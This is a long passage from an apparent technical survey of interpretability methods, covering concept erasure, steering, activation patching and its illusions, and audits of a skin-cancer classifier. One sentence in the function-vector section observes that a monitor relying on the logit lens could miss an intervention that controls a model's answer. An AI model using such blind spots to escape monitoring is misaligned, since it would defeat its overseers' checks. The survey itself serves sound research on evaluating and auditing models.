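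### Information that survives

An eraser can also remove too little. Suppose an activation is 0 for plain animals and either 1 or −1, equally often, for striped ones. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a linear probe cannot detect stripes and LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer could still distinguish the two groups by taking the absolute value. Belrose and colleagues report that methods for erasing one kind of non-linear information do not generalise well to other kinds. They suspect that a general solution is not feasible unless the analyst knows in detail how the data arose.

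In a transformer, later layers can also recover the concept from other tokens. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible but erased the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how extended an object in the sky is. After the next attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as it could without the erasure. The study does not establish whether the network rebuilt the same representation or formed a different one.

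Unchanged performance is therefore weak evidence against use, as Barez and colleagues also warn.

Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent recovery by erasing the concept at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the second, fit another eraser there, and continued through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited network could fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

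Researchers erased part-of-speech information from the activations of two families of language models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA-30B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between activations raised the loss to 3.16, so using only that method would have overestimated the effect.

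The results suggest that LLaMA relies heavily on linear information about parts of speech. For Pythia-12B, however, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while a baseline that uses only the frequency of each word piece has a loss of 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than this baseline, so the edits probably did other damage.

### Completeness and selectivity

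Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking an intervention's completeness and selectivity before drawing conclusions from it. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changed other concepts. This selectivity is unrelated to the selectivity score for control tasks.

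To measure both, the analyst trains separate validation probes on new examples in which the concepts are independent. If a validation probe for a yes-or-no concept gives a probability of $p$ after erasure, then

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a completeness of 1, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.2. Selectivity is 1 if the validation probes for other concepts give the same probabilities as before, and falls as those probabilities change. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

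They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The intervention was supposed to erase whether the subject is singular or plural without erasing whether "keys" is. At the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. RLACE, which searches for a small set of directions whose removal defeats the best linear probe, scored 0.30 and 0.78. An edit that used INLP's probes to switch the subject between singular and plural, instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

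Canby and colleagues attribute the problem to erasure itself. English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence produces the erased activations, whereas switching the number corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys". For similar reasons, Toker and colleagues used LEACE in their benchmark only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and not for concepts such as gender.

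LEACE also fails to produce a neutral state, because it moves every group's mean activation to the overall mean, which depends on how common the concept is. If 10 per cent of the photographs show stripes, the mean after erasure is a tenth of the way from the plain mean to the striped mean.

But a low completeness score does not always mean that information remains. If a validation probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every erased activation, its output is the same for singular and plural subjects, yet completeness is only 0.1. The probe was not trained on erased activations, so its confidence may be meaningless. An analyst can train a new probe on the erased activations to test whether the concept is still detectable.

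*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how well a linear direction distinguished a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, before and after concept removal. For Llama-3B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, the area under the ROC curve was initially between 91 and 94 per cent. It fell to between 72 and 75 per cent after 32 rounds of INLP, and to about 50 per cent with RLACE.

### Tests on newer models

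Recent studies use stricter controls. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) compares each erasure with 20 random subspaces of the same size instead of one, and requires nearly all of them to have little effect. The model Gemma-4 failed this check, so the study did not count its results. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) examines networks trained on recordings of brain activity. It calls a property causal only if a probe can detect it, erasing it lowers performance by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests, and the drop is larger than for random erasure.

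The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts to which Minerva-7B gave a false answer despite apparently representing the true one. Removing the direction for the false answer's token corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction changed 7 answers but corrected none.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, compared several erasers in Qwen2.5-7B. They used 30 pairs of yes-or-no questions, swapping cause and effect within each pair so that the correct answer changed. They extracted the main direction of the activation differences within such pairs at layer 27, near the output. Removing this direction reduced the difference between the model's next-word predictions for the two questions in a pair by 96 per cent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model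 uses this direction to distinguish the two questions.

However, using LEACE to erase the answer label reduced the difference by only 22 per cent. The extracted direction may therefore have encoded other differences between the questions, such as word order. Removing the main difference between two activation vectors this close to the output tends to make the predictions similar, whatever that difference represents. Shifting the activations along the extracted direction also did not reliably change the model's answers.

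## Adding or swapping the concept inside the network

Erasing a concept can leave the activations in a state that no real input produces, such as one that represents a noun as neither singular nor plural. An analyst can instead add the concept to the activations along a chosen direction, or swap its value for the value from another input. If the output changes as expected, this shows that changing the activations along that direction can change the output, but not that the network uses the direction to produce its output when nobody intervenes.

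### Steering and patching along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction $v$ to the activations:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha v.$$

When $v$ has length 1, $\alpha$ is the length of the step, and a negative $\alpha$ moves the activations away from the concept. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, so the resulting activations may not resemble those of any real input.

Activation patching takes its values from a second input. The study of the object-counting network replaced whole tokens in this way, but an analyst can also patch along a single direction. Let $a_A$ be the activations for the input that supplies the value and $a_B$ the activations to be changed. Then

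$$\tilde a_B = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v.$$

If $A$ is a zebra, $B$ a plain horse and $v$ the stripes direction, the patched activations have the zebra's value along $v$ and the horse's values in every perpendicular direction. The edit is never longer than the difference between $a_A$ and $a_B$, which keeps its size realistic, but the resulting combination of values might not occur for any photograph.

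Steering can make a concept appear to affect the output when it doesn't. In the earlier example with two correlated activations, steering along the filter direction lowers the output, although stripes have no effect on it. This happens because the filter detects stripes mainly through one activation, while steering along its direction changes the output through the other. Patching along a direction can mislead in the same way, even though the patched values come from real inputs.

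### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$. The weights from the input to the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are $(0, 2, 1)$, so

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through unit $h_3$ alone. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and unit $h_2$ has a strong connection to the output but is always 0.

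Suppose an analyst runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in values from a run on $x' = 5$.

| Patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the output exactly as patching $h_3$ does, although patching either unit alone does nothing. The component along the summed direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in one run and $5/\sqrt{2}$ in the other. Swapping it adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The change in $h_1$ has no effect, but the change in $h_2$ raises the output by 4. In general, the patched output is

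$$2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'.$$

The inputs differ in $h_1$, but the output changes because of $h_2$, which is always 0 in normal operation. An analyst who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the summed direction carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues describe an interpretability illusion in activation patching. It requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but cannot affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies. When the patch is made along the sum of the two, variation in the disconnected direction moves the activation along the dormant one, which can change the output.

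### The same effect in GPT-2

Large language models have many disconnected directions. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In the small version of GPT-2, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and converts them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

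Makelov and colleagues studied unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone, the model should name Mary. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

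To find directions for this signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the desired output. Here, the desired output was the one the model would give if the two names had switched places. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8.

They then split each direction into a part that later weights read and a part that those weights cancel. For the MLP, they used the weights that produce its output, and for the residual stream, the weights that three name-copying heads use to read it. If a direction carries a signal the model uses, patching along the readable part alone should have nearly the same effect as patching along the whole direction.

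The table shows the percentage by which the model's preference for the correct name fell. This preference is the correct name's score minus the wrong name's score. A reduction above 100 per cent means the wrong name scored higher on average. The table also shows how often the model chose the wrong name.

| Patched | MLP: reduction (%) | MLP: wrong name (%) | Residual stream: reduction (%) | Residual stream: wrong name (%) |
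|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Readable part only | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Cancelled part only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| All the activations | −8.0 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The direction in the residual stream passes the test. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, and replacing all the MLP's activations slightly strengthens the correct answer. In unpatched runs, the part that cannot influence the output also distinguishes the two name orders much better than the rest of the MLP direction does, as the explanation predicts.

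Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction, and its effect was stronger than the original direction's. A successful patch in this MLP therefore may not reflect anything the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in many of the MLPs between two communicating parts of a model. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every update at a given word passes through it, and checking how the rest of the model reads the direction.

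They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the cancelled part of that direction. This may explain why editing a fact can work even at layers that do not appear to store it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They object that the test can reject a direction that both sides consider genuine. In the three-unit network, $h_3$ splits into a cancelled part and a readable part:

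$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

In the paper's calculation, patching along $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

That figure depends on the length of the readable part, which is about 0.45. The patching formula uses the direction twice, so the effect scales with the square of the vector's length. The readable part gives the full output of 5 when it is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but according to the formula it would make it smaller.

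However, rescaling does not make the test useful in this network. The output is a single number, so the readable part of every direction lies along the same line, $(0, 2, 1)$. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ therefore passes the rescaled test too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than $h_3$ keeps. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their example are artificial, because rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part of the MLP's activations has 768 dimensions.

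Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction produced the wrong name in only 4 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The other measure, the proportional fall in the model's preference for the correct name, can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large partial effect still matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would change the answer.

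The objection to the facts experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may simply have found a direction that produces the other answer. For the name task, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups also disagree about what such an effect means. Wu and colleagues argue that a successful patch reveals a fact about the network's structure, not an illusion. A layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, just as a network could compute $x$ as $x - x + x$, and patching one of them would expose it. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost exactly in so many layers, and the result with random weights supports their view. On either account, the MLP as a whole adds little to the correct answer, so the patch along one direction overstates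 what the MLP does in normal operation. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Intervening on a learned direction often changes the output more than replacing all the activations at the same place (whole-state patching). In GPT-2, for example, the residual-stream direction gives a reduction of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for whole-state patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method that learned the direction. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that place.

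Let $\Delta = a_A - a_B$ be the difference between the two activation vectors, and $g$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, the effects of replacing the whole state and of patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 are

$$\text{whole} = g \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{part} = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the partial effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect a single direction can have is

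$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \Delta + \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big),$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$. In the three-unit network, changing the input from 1 to 5 gives $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$, and the gradient is $(0, 2, 1)$. Replacing the whole state raises the output by 4, but patching along the halfway direction would raise it by about 8.3. A method that rewards the largest effect would choose that direction, although it represents the input less accurately than $h_3$ does.

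Patching along $\Delta$, rescaled to length 1, gives exactly $g \cdot \Delta$. This supports using the pattern direction, since a difference of means estimates the average $\Delta$. In the experiments, patching along differences of means had effects close to those of whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. When they trained the directions to raise the probability of the other input's answer, patching along the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the entire input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical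 error was 3 per cent. Both runs started from the same directions, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

They then tested individual words at many layers in six of the smaller models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole input.

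Tanyel and Ayvaz found one large discrepancy between two ways of patching Qwen2.5-0.5B as it completed a film review containing the words "I cherished it". At layer 10, replacing the whole state of "cherished" with that of a negative verb had about 10 per cent of the effect of switching the entire review, while patching along the learned direction had 86 per cent. The second figure fell to 9 per cent when they kept the later attention weights fixed, which shows that the direction had worked mainly by making later layers attend more to this word.

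Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to every effect of patching along a learned direction, and attributing any excess in the learned-direction effect to the method. If patching the whole state at a place has no effect, an effect from patching along a learned direction there is not evidence that the network uses that place. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed.

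The comparison does not detect every misleading direction. In the three-unit network, patching along the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole state. Whole-state patching also transfers every difference between the two inputs, so its effect can be attributed to a single concept only if the inputs differ in nothing else.

### Taking a truth probe apart

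The study of truth in Gemma-2-9B, described in the opening section, tested a probe direction by removing parts of it. Each part was a feature from a dictionary, with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$. To remove a set of features $S$, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted its contribution:

$$\tilde a = a - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i.$$

Removing 54 of the shared features, those that ranked high for both the probe and the model, flipped 27 per cent of answers. The share peaked at 31 per cent with 96 features removed, then fell to 10 per cent with 126 because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

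Tiwari and colleagues also removed the entire probe direction, which flipped 18 per cent of answers. The direction therefore affects the output, but this result leaves open which of its components are responsible. The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and strength of activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
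| High in both the probe's and the model's rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient for the model's answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output about three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. The size of the edit does not explain this, because removing the aligned features took away more of the activation vector's length (13.9 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared features). The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not a sign that its output had broken down.

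The best set in the table also came from the probe. Alignment alone does not measure how strongly a feature is active, and a feature that is almost always off cannot contribute much. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe can help locate features that affect behaviour, provided its results are combined with activation strengths and tested by intervention.

The contrast was smaller on examples not used to produce the rankings, where removing shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5 per cent. The study covers one layer of one model, and its results would be less clear with an ordinary logistic regression probe. Changing the strength of that probe's penalty could replace most of its 30 most heavily weighted features, even though its training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher.

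### Steering between related concepts

A concept often excludes its alternatives. A city in France is not in Germany, so a realistic edit should remove one concept as it adds the other. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, did this for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Given the text "Paris is part of", they changed the activations for "Paris" at every layer:

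$$\tilde a = a + \beta\, \lVert a \rVert\, (v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

Multiplying by $\lVert a \rVert$ keeps the edit proportional to the size of the activations, which can vary between layers. Sakata and colleagues found the directions by approximating the model's computation from "Paris" to "France" with a linear map and inverting it. They tested the directions on parts of each hierarchy that they had not used to fit the map, such as Asia and Africa.

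They measured how often the directions identified the correct parent, such as France for Paris, and how often steering made the new parent more probable than the old one. The table gives the results for two of their four models.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: parent identified (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: steering succeeded (%) | Qwen3 14B: parent identified (%) | Qwen3 14B: steering succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
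| Places | 76 | 63 | 76 | 55 |
| Research topics | 69 | 14 | 58 | 12 |
| People | 92 | 69 | 85 | 25 |
| Organisations | 96 | 75 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 90 | 65 | 80 | 12 |

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent in 80 per cent of cases but steered the answer in only 12 per cent. The model may still use the relation through other directions. The standard for successful steering was also modest, since the new parent only had to rank above the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the new parent the top choice in 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent before the edit.

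In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned directions succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of equal length. A disturbance of that size is therefore not enough by itself. But random directions are a weak control because they are usually nearly perpendicular to the ones that matter. Transferring directions between domains is a more informative test. A map fitted to one domain often still identified parents in another, but its steering success dropped sharply.

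Sakata and colleagues also checked whether their edits had the right consequences. They changed the direct parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, then asked the model about the larger regions. The model now ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia, although they had not edited either relation directly. When an edit to a place in Llama 3.1 8B should have changed all three levels, the direct parent changed in 30 per cent of cases, and the two higher levels in 56 and 63 per cent. When the higher levels should have stayed the same, they did so in about 85 per cent of cases. Consistent changes like these are better evidence that the model represents the hierarchy than a single changed word is, though the model often failed to make them.

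### Emotion concepts in Claude

Researchers at AI companies apply similar methods to the models they deploy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and extracted a characteristic activation vector for each emotion. They then tested the vectors on a large and varied collection of documents. Anthropic concludes that the model's representations of its assistant character's emotional reactions affect its behaviour, whether or not they correspond to feelings.

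Other documents can show whether a vector tracks an emotion outside the stories used to compute it, but testing whether the vector affects the model's behaviour requires an intervention. Stories about different emotions may differ in topic, so a vector for grief might partly represent funerals. To control for this, an analyst could also steer with a vector of equal length computed from stories on the same topic but with a different emotion.

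### Steering towards an answer that cannot be read

Steering can also work at a layer where the answer is not yet readable. A function vector represents a task rather than an answer. To compute one, an analyst shows a language model several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and measures how the examples shift the average activations. Adding this shift to the activations for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

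In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected such vectors to work only where the correct answer was already readable. Nadaf read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to the activations of an earlier layer. Steering was at least as accurate as the logit lens in all 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. The lens could read the answer where steering failed in only 3 of them. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

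More flexible decoders recovered the answer in some cases where steering had worked but the answer had not been readable. Adjusting the lens separately for each layer made it readable in only 1 of 14 such cases. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a non-linear probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in 5 of 10 cases, and every decoder failed in the other 5.

This is consistent with the many studies in which a probe detects a concept that the network does not use. The logit lens is used to check for the final answer with the model's own output weights, whereas those studies trained a new classifier to detect an attribute of the input. A vector can specify the task for later layers without containing the answer, which those layers have yet to compute. The task itself might still be linearly detectable at the layer where steering works.

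In the Llama and Gemma models, function vectors changed the final output, but the logit lens did not detect their effect in the intermediate layers, although it did in Mistral models. A monitor that relies on the logit lens could therefore miss an intervention that controls the model's answer.

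## Auditing a skin-cancer classifier for image artifacts

Photographs of skin lesions often contain artifacts unrelated to disease, such as a ruler, a plaster, a printed timestamp or the dark edge of a microscope lens. If an artifact is more common in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a network may learn to treat it as a sign of melanoma.

The most direct test is to photograph the same skin with and without the artifact. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) did this with purple surgical ink around 130 lesions, testing a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier correctly identified 90 of the 107 harmless moles as harmless without ink, but only 49 with it. The ink was physically on the skin, so flaws in an image generator can't explain the difference.

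The researchers also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, and the classifier then classified 104 of the moles as harmless. That is more than in the unmarked photographs, so cropping must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing the surrounding skin. In a similar experiment, summarised by Physician's Weekly, researchers superimposed scale bars on skin images. Four of the scale bars reduced the share of harmless lesions correctly classified to between 0 and 43.9 per cent.

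Most auditors have only an archive of old photographs. Masking an artifact in them may not isolate its effect on the classifier, because artifacts can overlap the parts of the image that matter for the diagnosis (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*). Auditors often look for the artifact in the network's activations instead.

### Re-examining a published melanoma analysis

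Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, used concept directions to find and correct such shortcuts. Dark corners were much more common in their photographs of melanoma than in those of benign lesions. They trained a direction for each of five artifacts and 12 clinical concepts, using 70 images with the concept and 70 without it. They then replaced the network's final layer with one that takes only the scores along these directions as input, and penalised it for relying on a chosen artifact.

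In one test, every melanoma in the training set had dark corners, but the test set did not follow this pattern. The original network recognised 23 per cent of the test melanomas, and the corrected one 85 per cent. For air pockets, the same correction raised the figure only from 56 to 60 per cent. The dark-corner result is good evidence that the original network relied on dark corners and that the direction captured enough of them to suppress the shortcut. It does not show that the clinical directions represent the concepts they are named after.

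Nicolson and colleagues examined that question on a similar public dataset, because the original was not available. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and calculated TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not done. The classifiers for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random images, but 60 to 75 per cent accurate when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

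The change also altered what the directions represented. Concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two directions were similar because they used the same negative images.

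A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose $a_1$ records whether a lesion has visible vessels and $a_2$ records how irregular they are. The mean activations are $(0, 0)$ for lesions without vessels, $(2, -1)$ for regular vessels and $(2, 1)$ for irregular ones. Subtracting the mean for lesions without vessels gives the directions

$$d_{\text{regular}} = (2, -1), \qquad d_{\text{irregular}} = (2, 1).$$

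If the network's output is $a_1$, both TCAV scores are 1, even though the output does not change along $(0, 2)$, the direction from regular to irregular vessels. An auditor who calculated only the score for irregular vessels might wrongly conclude that irregularity raises the network's output.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of negative examples could produce meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical concepts. The directions from one set barely detected the concepts, and those from the other apparently represented something else. The scores still looked reassuring, because many agreed across layers, both sets gave broadly similar scores, and the irregular forms of the concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

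The artifact directions were better, with accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent. Nicolson and colleagues also checked where in the image each direction had its largest weights. For dark corners, the largest weights were in the corners in early layers, as they should be. For dark borders, they were mainly along the top, so the researchers randomly flipped the example images and retrained the directions. This made the classifiers more accurate but hardly changed where the largest weights were.

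Even with these checks, the audit did not settle whether the network used the artifacts. The evidence for dark corners was weak. The score for rulers was above neutral at one layer and below it at another, although the directions at the two layers were almost equally accurate. Nicolson and colleagues did not test whether adding or removing a ruler changed the output.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

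*ICON decomposition* analyses concepts together, whereas TCAV and linear probes score each one separately. ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts") divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts, the class and an unexplained remainder.

The auditor needs a few hundred images with labels for the class and every concept. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with one row per image, and $C$ the table of labels, including the class. ICON rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible:

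$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \text{Cov}(Hu,\ Cv), \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1.$$

After finding a pair of weighted sums, ICON subtracts from each table the part that its sum accounts for, then searches the remainder for another pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between the tables. The sums of activations are uncorrelated with each other, so ICON can add up the variance they account for.

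The other step divides this variance among the labels. For each pair, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights in $v$ and adds them in that order to a regression that predicts $Hu$. Each label receives only the variance it explains beyond the labels already in the regression. Statisticians call this a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares. Added up over all pairs and divided by the layer's total variance, the results satisfy

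$$\sum_k \text{share}_k + \text{unexplained share} = 1.$$

Suppose a layer has one activation, which equals the melanoma label, and the lens label has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma in the auditing data. A linear regression on this activation then explains 64 per cent of the variance in the lens label, although the activation records only melanoma. ICON puts melanoma first because melanoma has the larger weight. Melanoma explains all the variance in the activation, so the lens gets a share of 0.

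### A simulation with known truth

The researchers tested ICON on small synthetic images in which they controlled every cause. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the image. The other 85 had no effect on it, but 60 of them were correlated with concepts that did. The researchers trained 90 networks on six versions of the data and defined a concept's true importance at a layer as

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big(E[H \mid do(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)},$$

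the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting the concept $z$ to its different values. They measured error on a scale from 0 for perfect agreement with the true shares to 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and real causes rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. One layer before the output, ICON reached its full accuracy with about 250 images. The closest competitor, a measure based on ordinary multiple regression, needed about 5,000 to match it.

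The comparison favours ICON to some extent, because true importance is itself a share of variance, unlike the scores from probes and TCAV. True importance also measures what a layer contains, which can differ from what the network uses. Two layers before the output, 72 to 84 per cent of it belonged to concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the correct answer. At the output, those concepts accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent. A large share in a hidden layer is therefore weak evidence of use. The output is the most relevant layer for an audit, and ICON did no better than multiple regression there.

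### Inserting a lens edge and a timestamp

The researchers used a public collection of 25,331 images, removed the 795 that already showed a microscope lens, and inserted artificial lens edges into some of the melanoma images. They trained ten networks, increasing the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points. The list for ICON contained nine diagnostic classes and nine artifacts, including seven natural artifacts labelled by Pahde and colleagues.

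To measure each network's reliance on the lens, the researchers compared its accuracy on test images with and without the inserted lenses. The lenses raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in the network trained with 10 per cent and by 7.0 points in the one trained with 90 per cent. This comparison intervenes directly on the input, but it covers only melanomas, so it does not show how many benign lesions the network would call melanoma if they had a lens edge.

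The researchers then audited all ten networks on the same images, with the lens in 10 per cent of the melanomas. At the output, the lens's share rose with the networks' reliance on it, from about 0 to 43 per cent. Both the network trained without lenses and the one trained with 40 per cent represented the lens in early layers, because it was visible in the image. The network trained without lenses had filtered it out at least four layers before the output, while the other kept it through to the output.

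The 43 per cent is a share of the variance that the 18 listed variables explained together, not of the total variance. At the output, these variables left about 55 per cent of the variance unexplained in the network trained without lenses and 42 per cent in the one trained with 40 per cent lenses. If 42 per cent was unexplained, 43 per cent of the explained variance would be about 25 per cent of the total. In the hidden layers, about 80 per cent or more was unexplained.

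Another test used only the clean network, which had never seen a lens edge in training. The researchers audited it on nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers. The linear probe's share rose to as much as 12 per cent; equal scores for all 18 variables would have given each 5.6 per cent. The probe could partly infer the lens from the network's information about melanoma.

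A similar test used timestamps, which no network had seen in training. The researchers took the network trained with lenses in 40 per cent of the melanomas and added timestamps to some of the images with a lens. As the correlation between the timestamp and the lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's share for the timestamp again stayed below 1 per cent, while the probe's share rose with the correlation. TCAV scores based on filter directions varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent of the total across sets of images. Those based on pattern directions stayed at about 9 per cent, so using a better direction did not correct the error.

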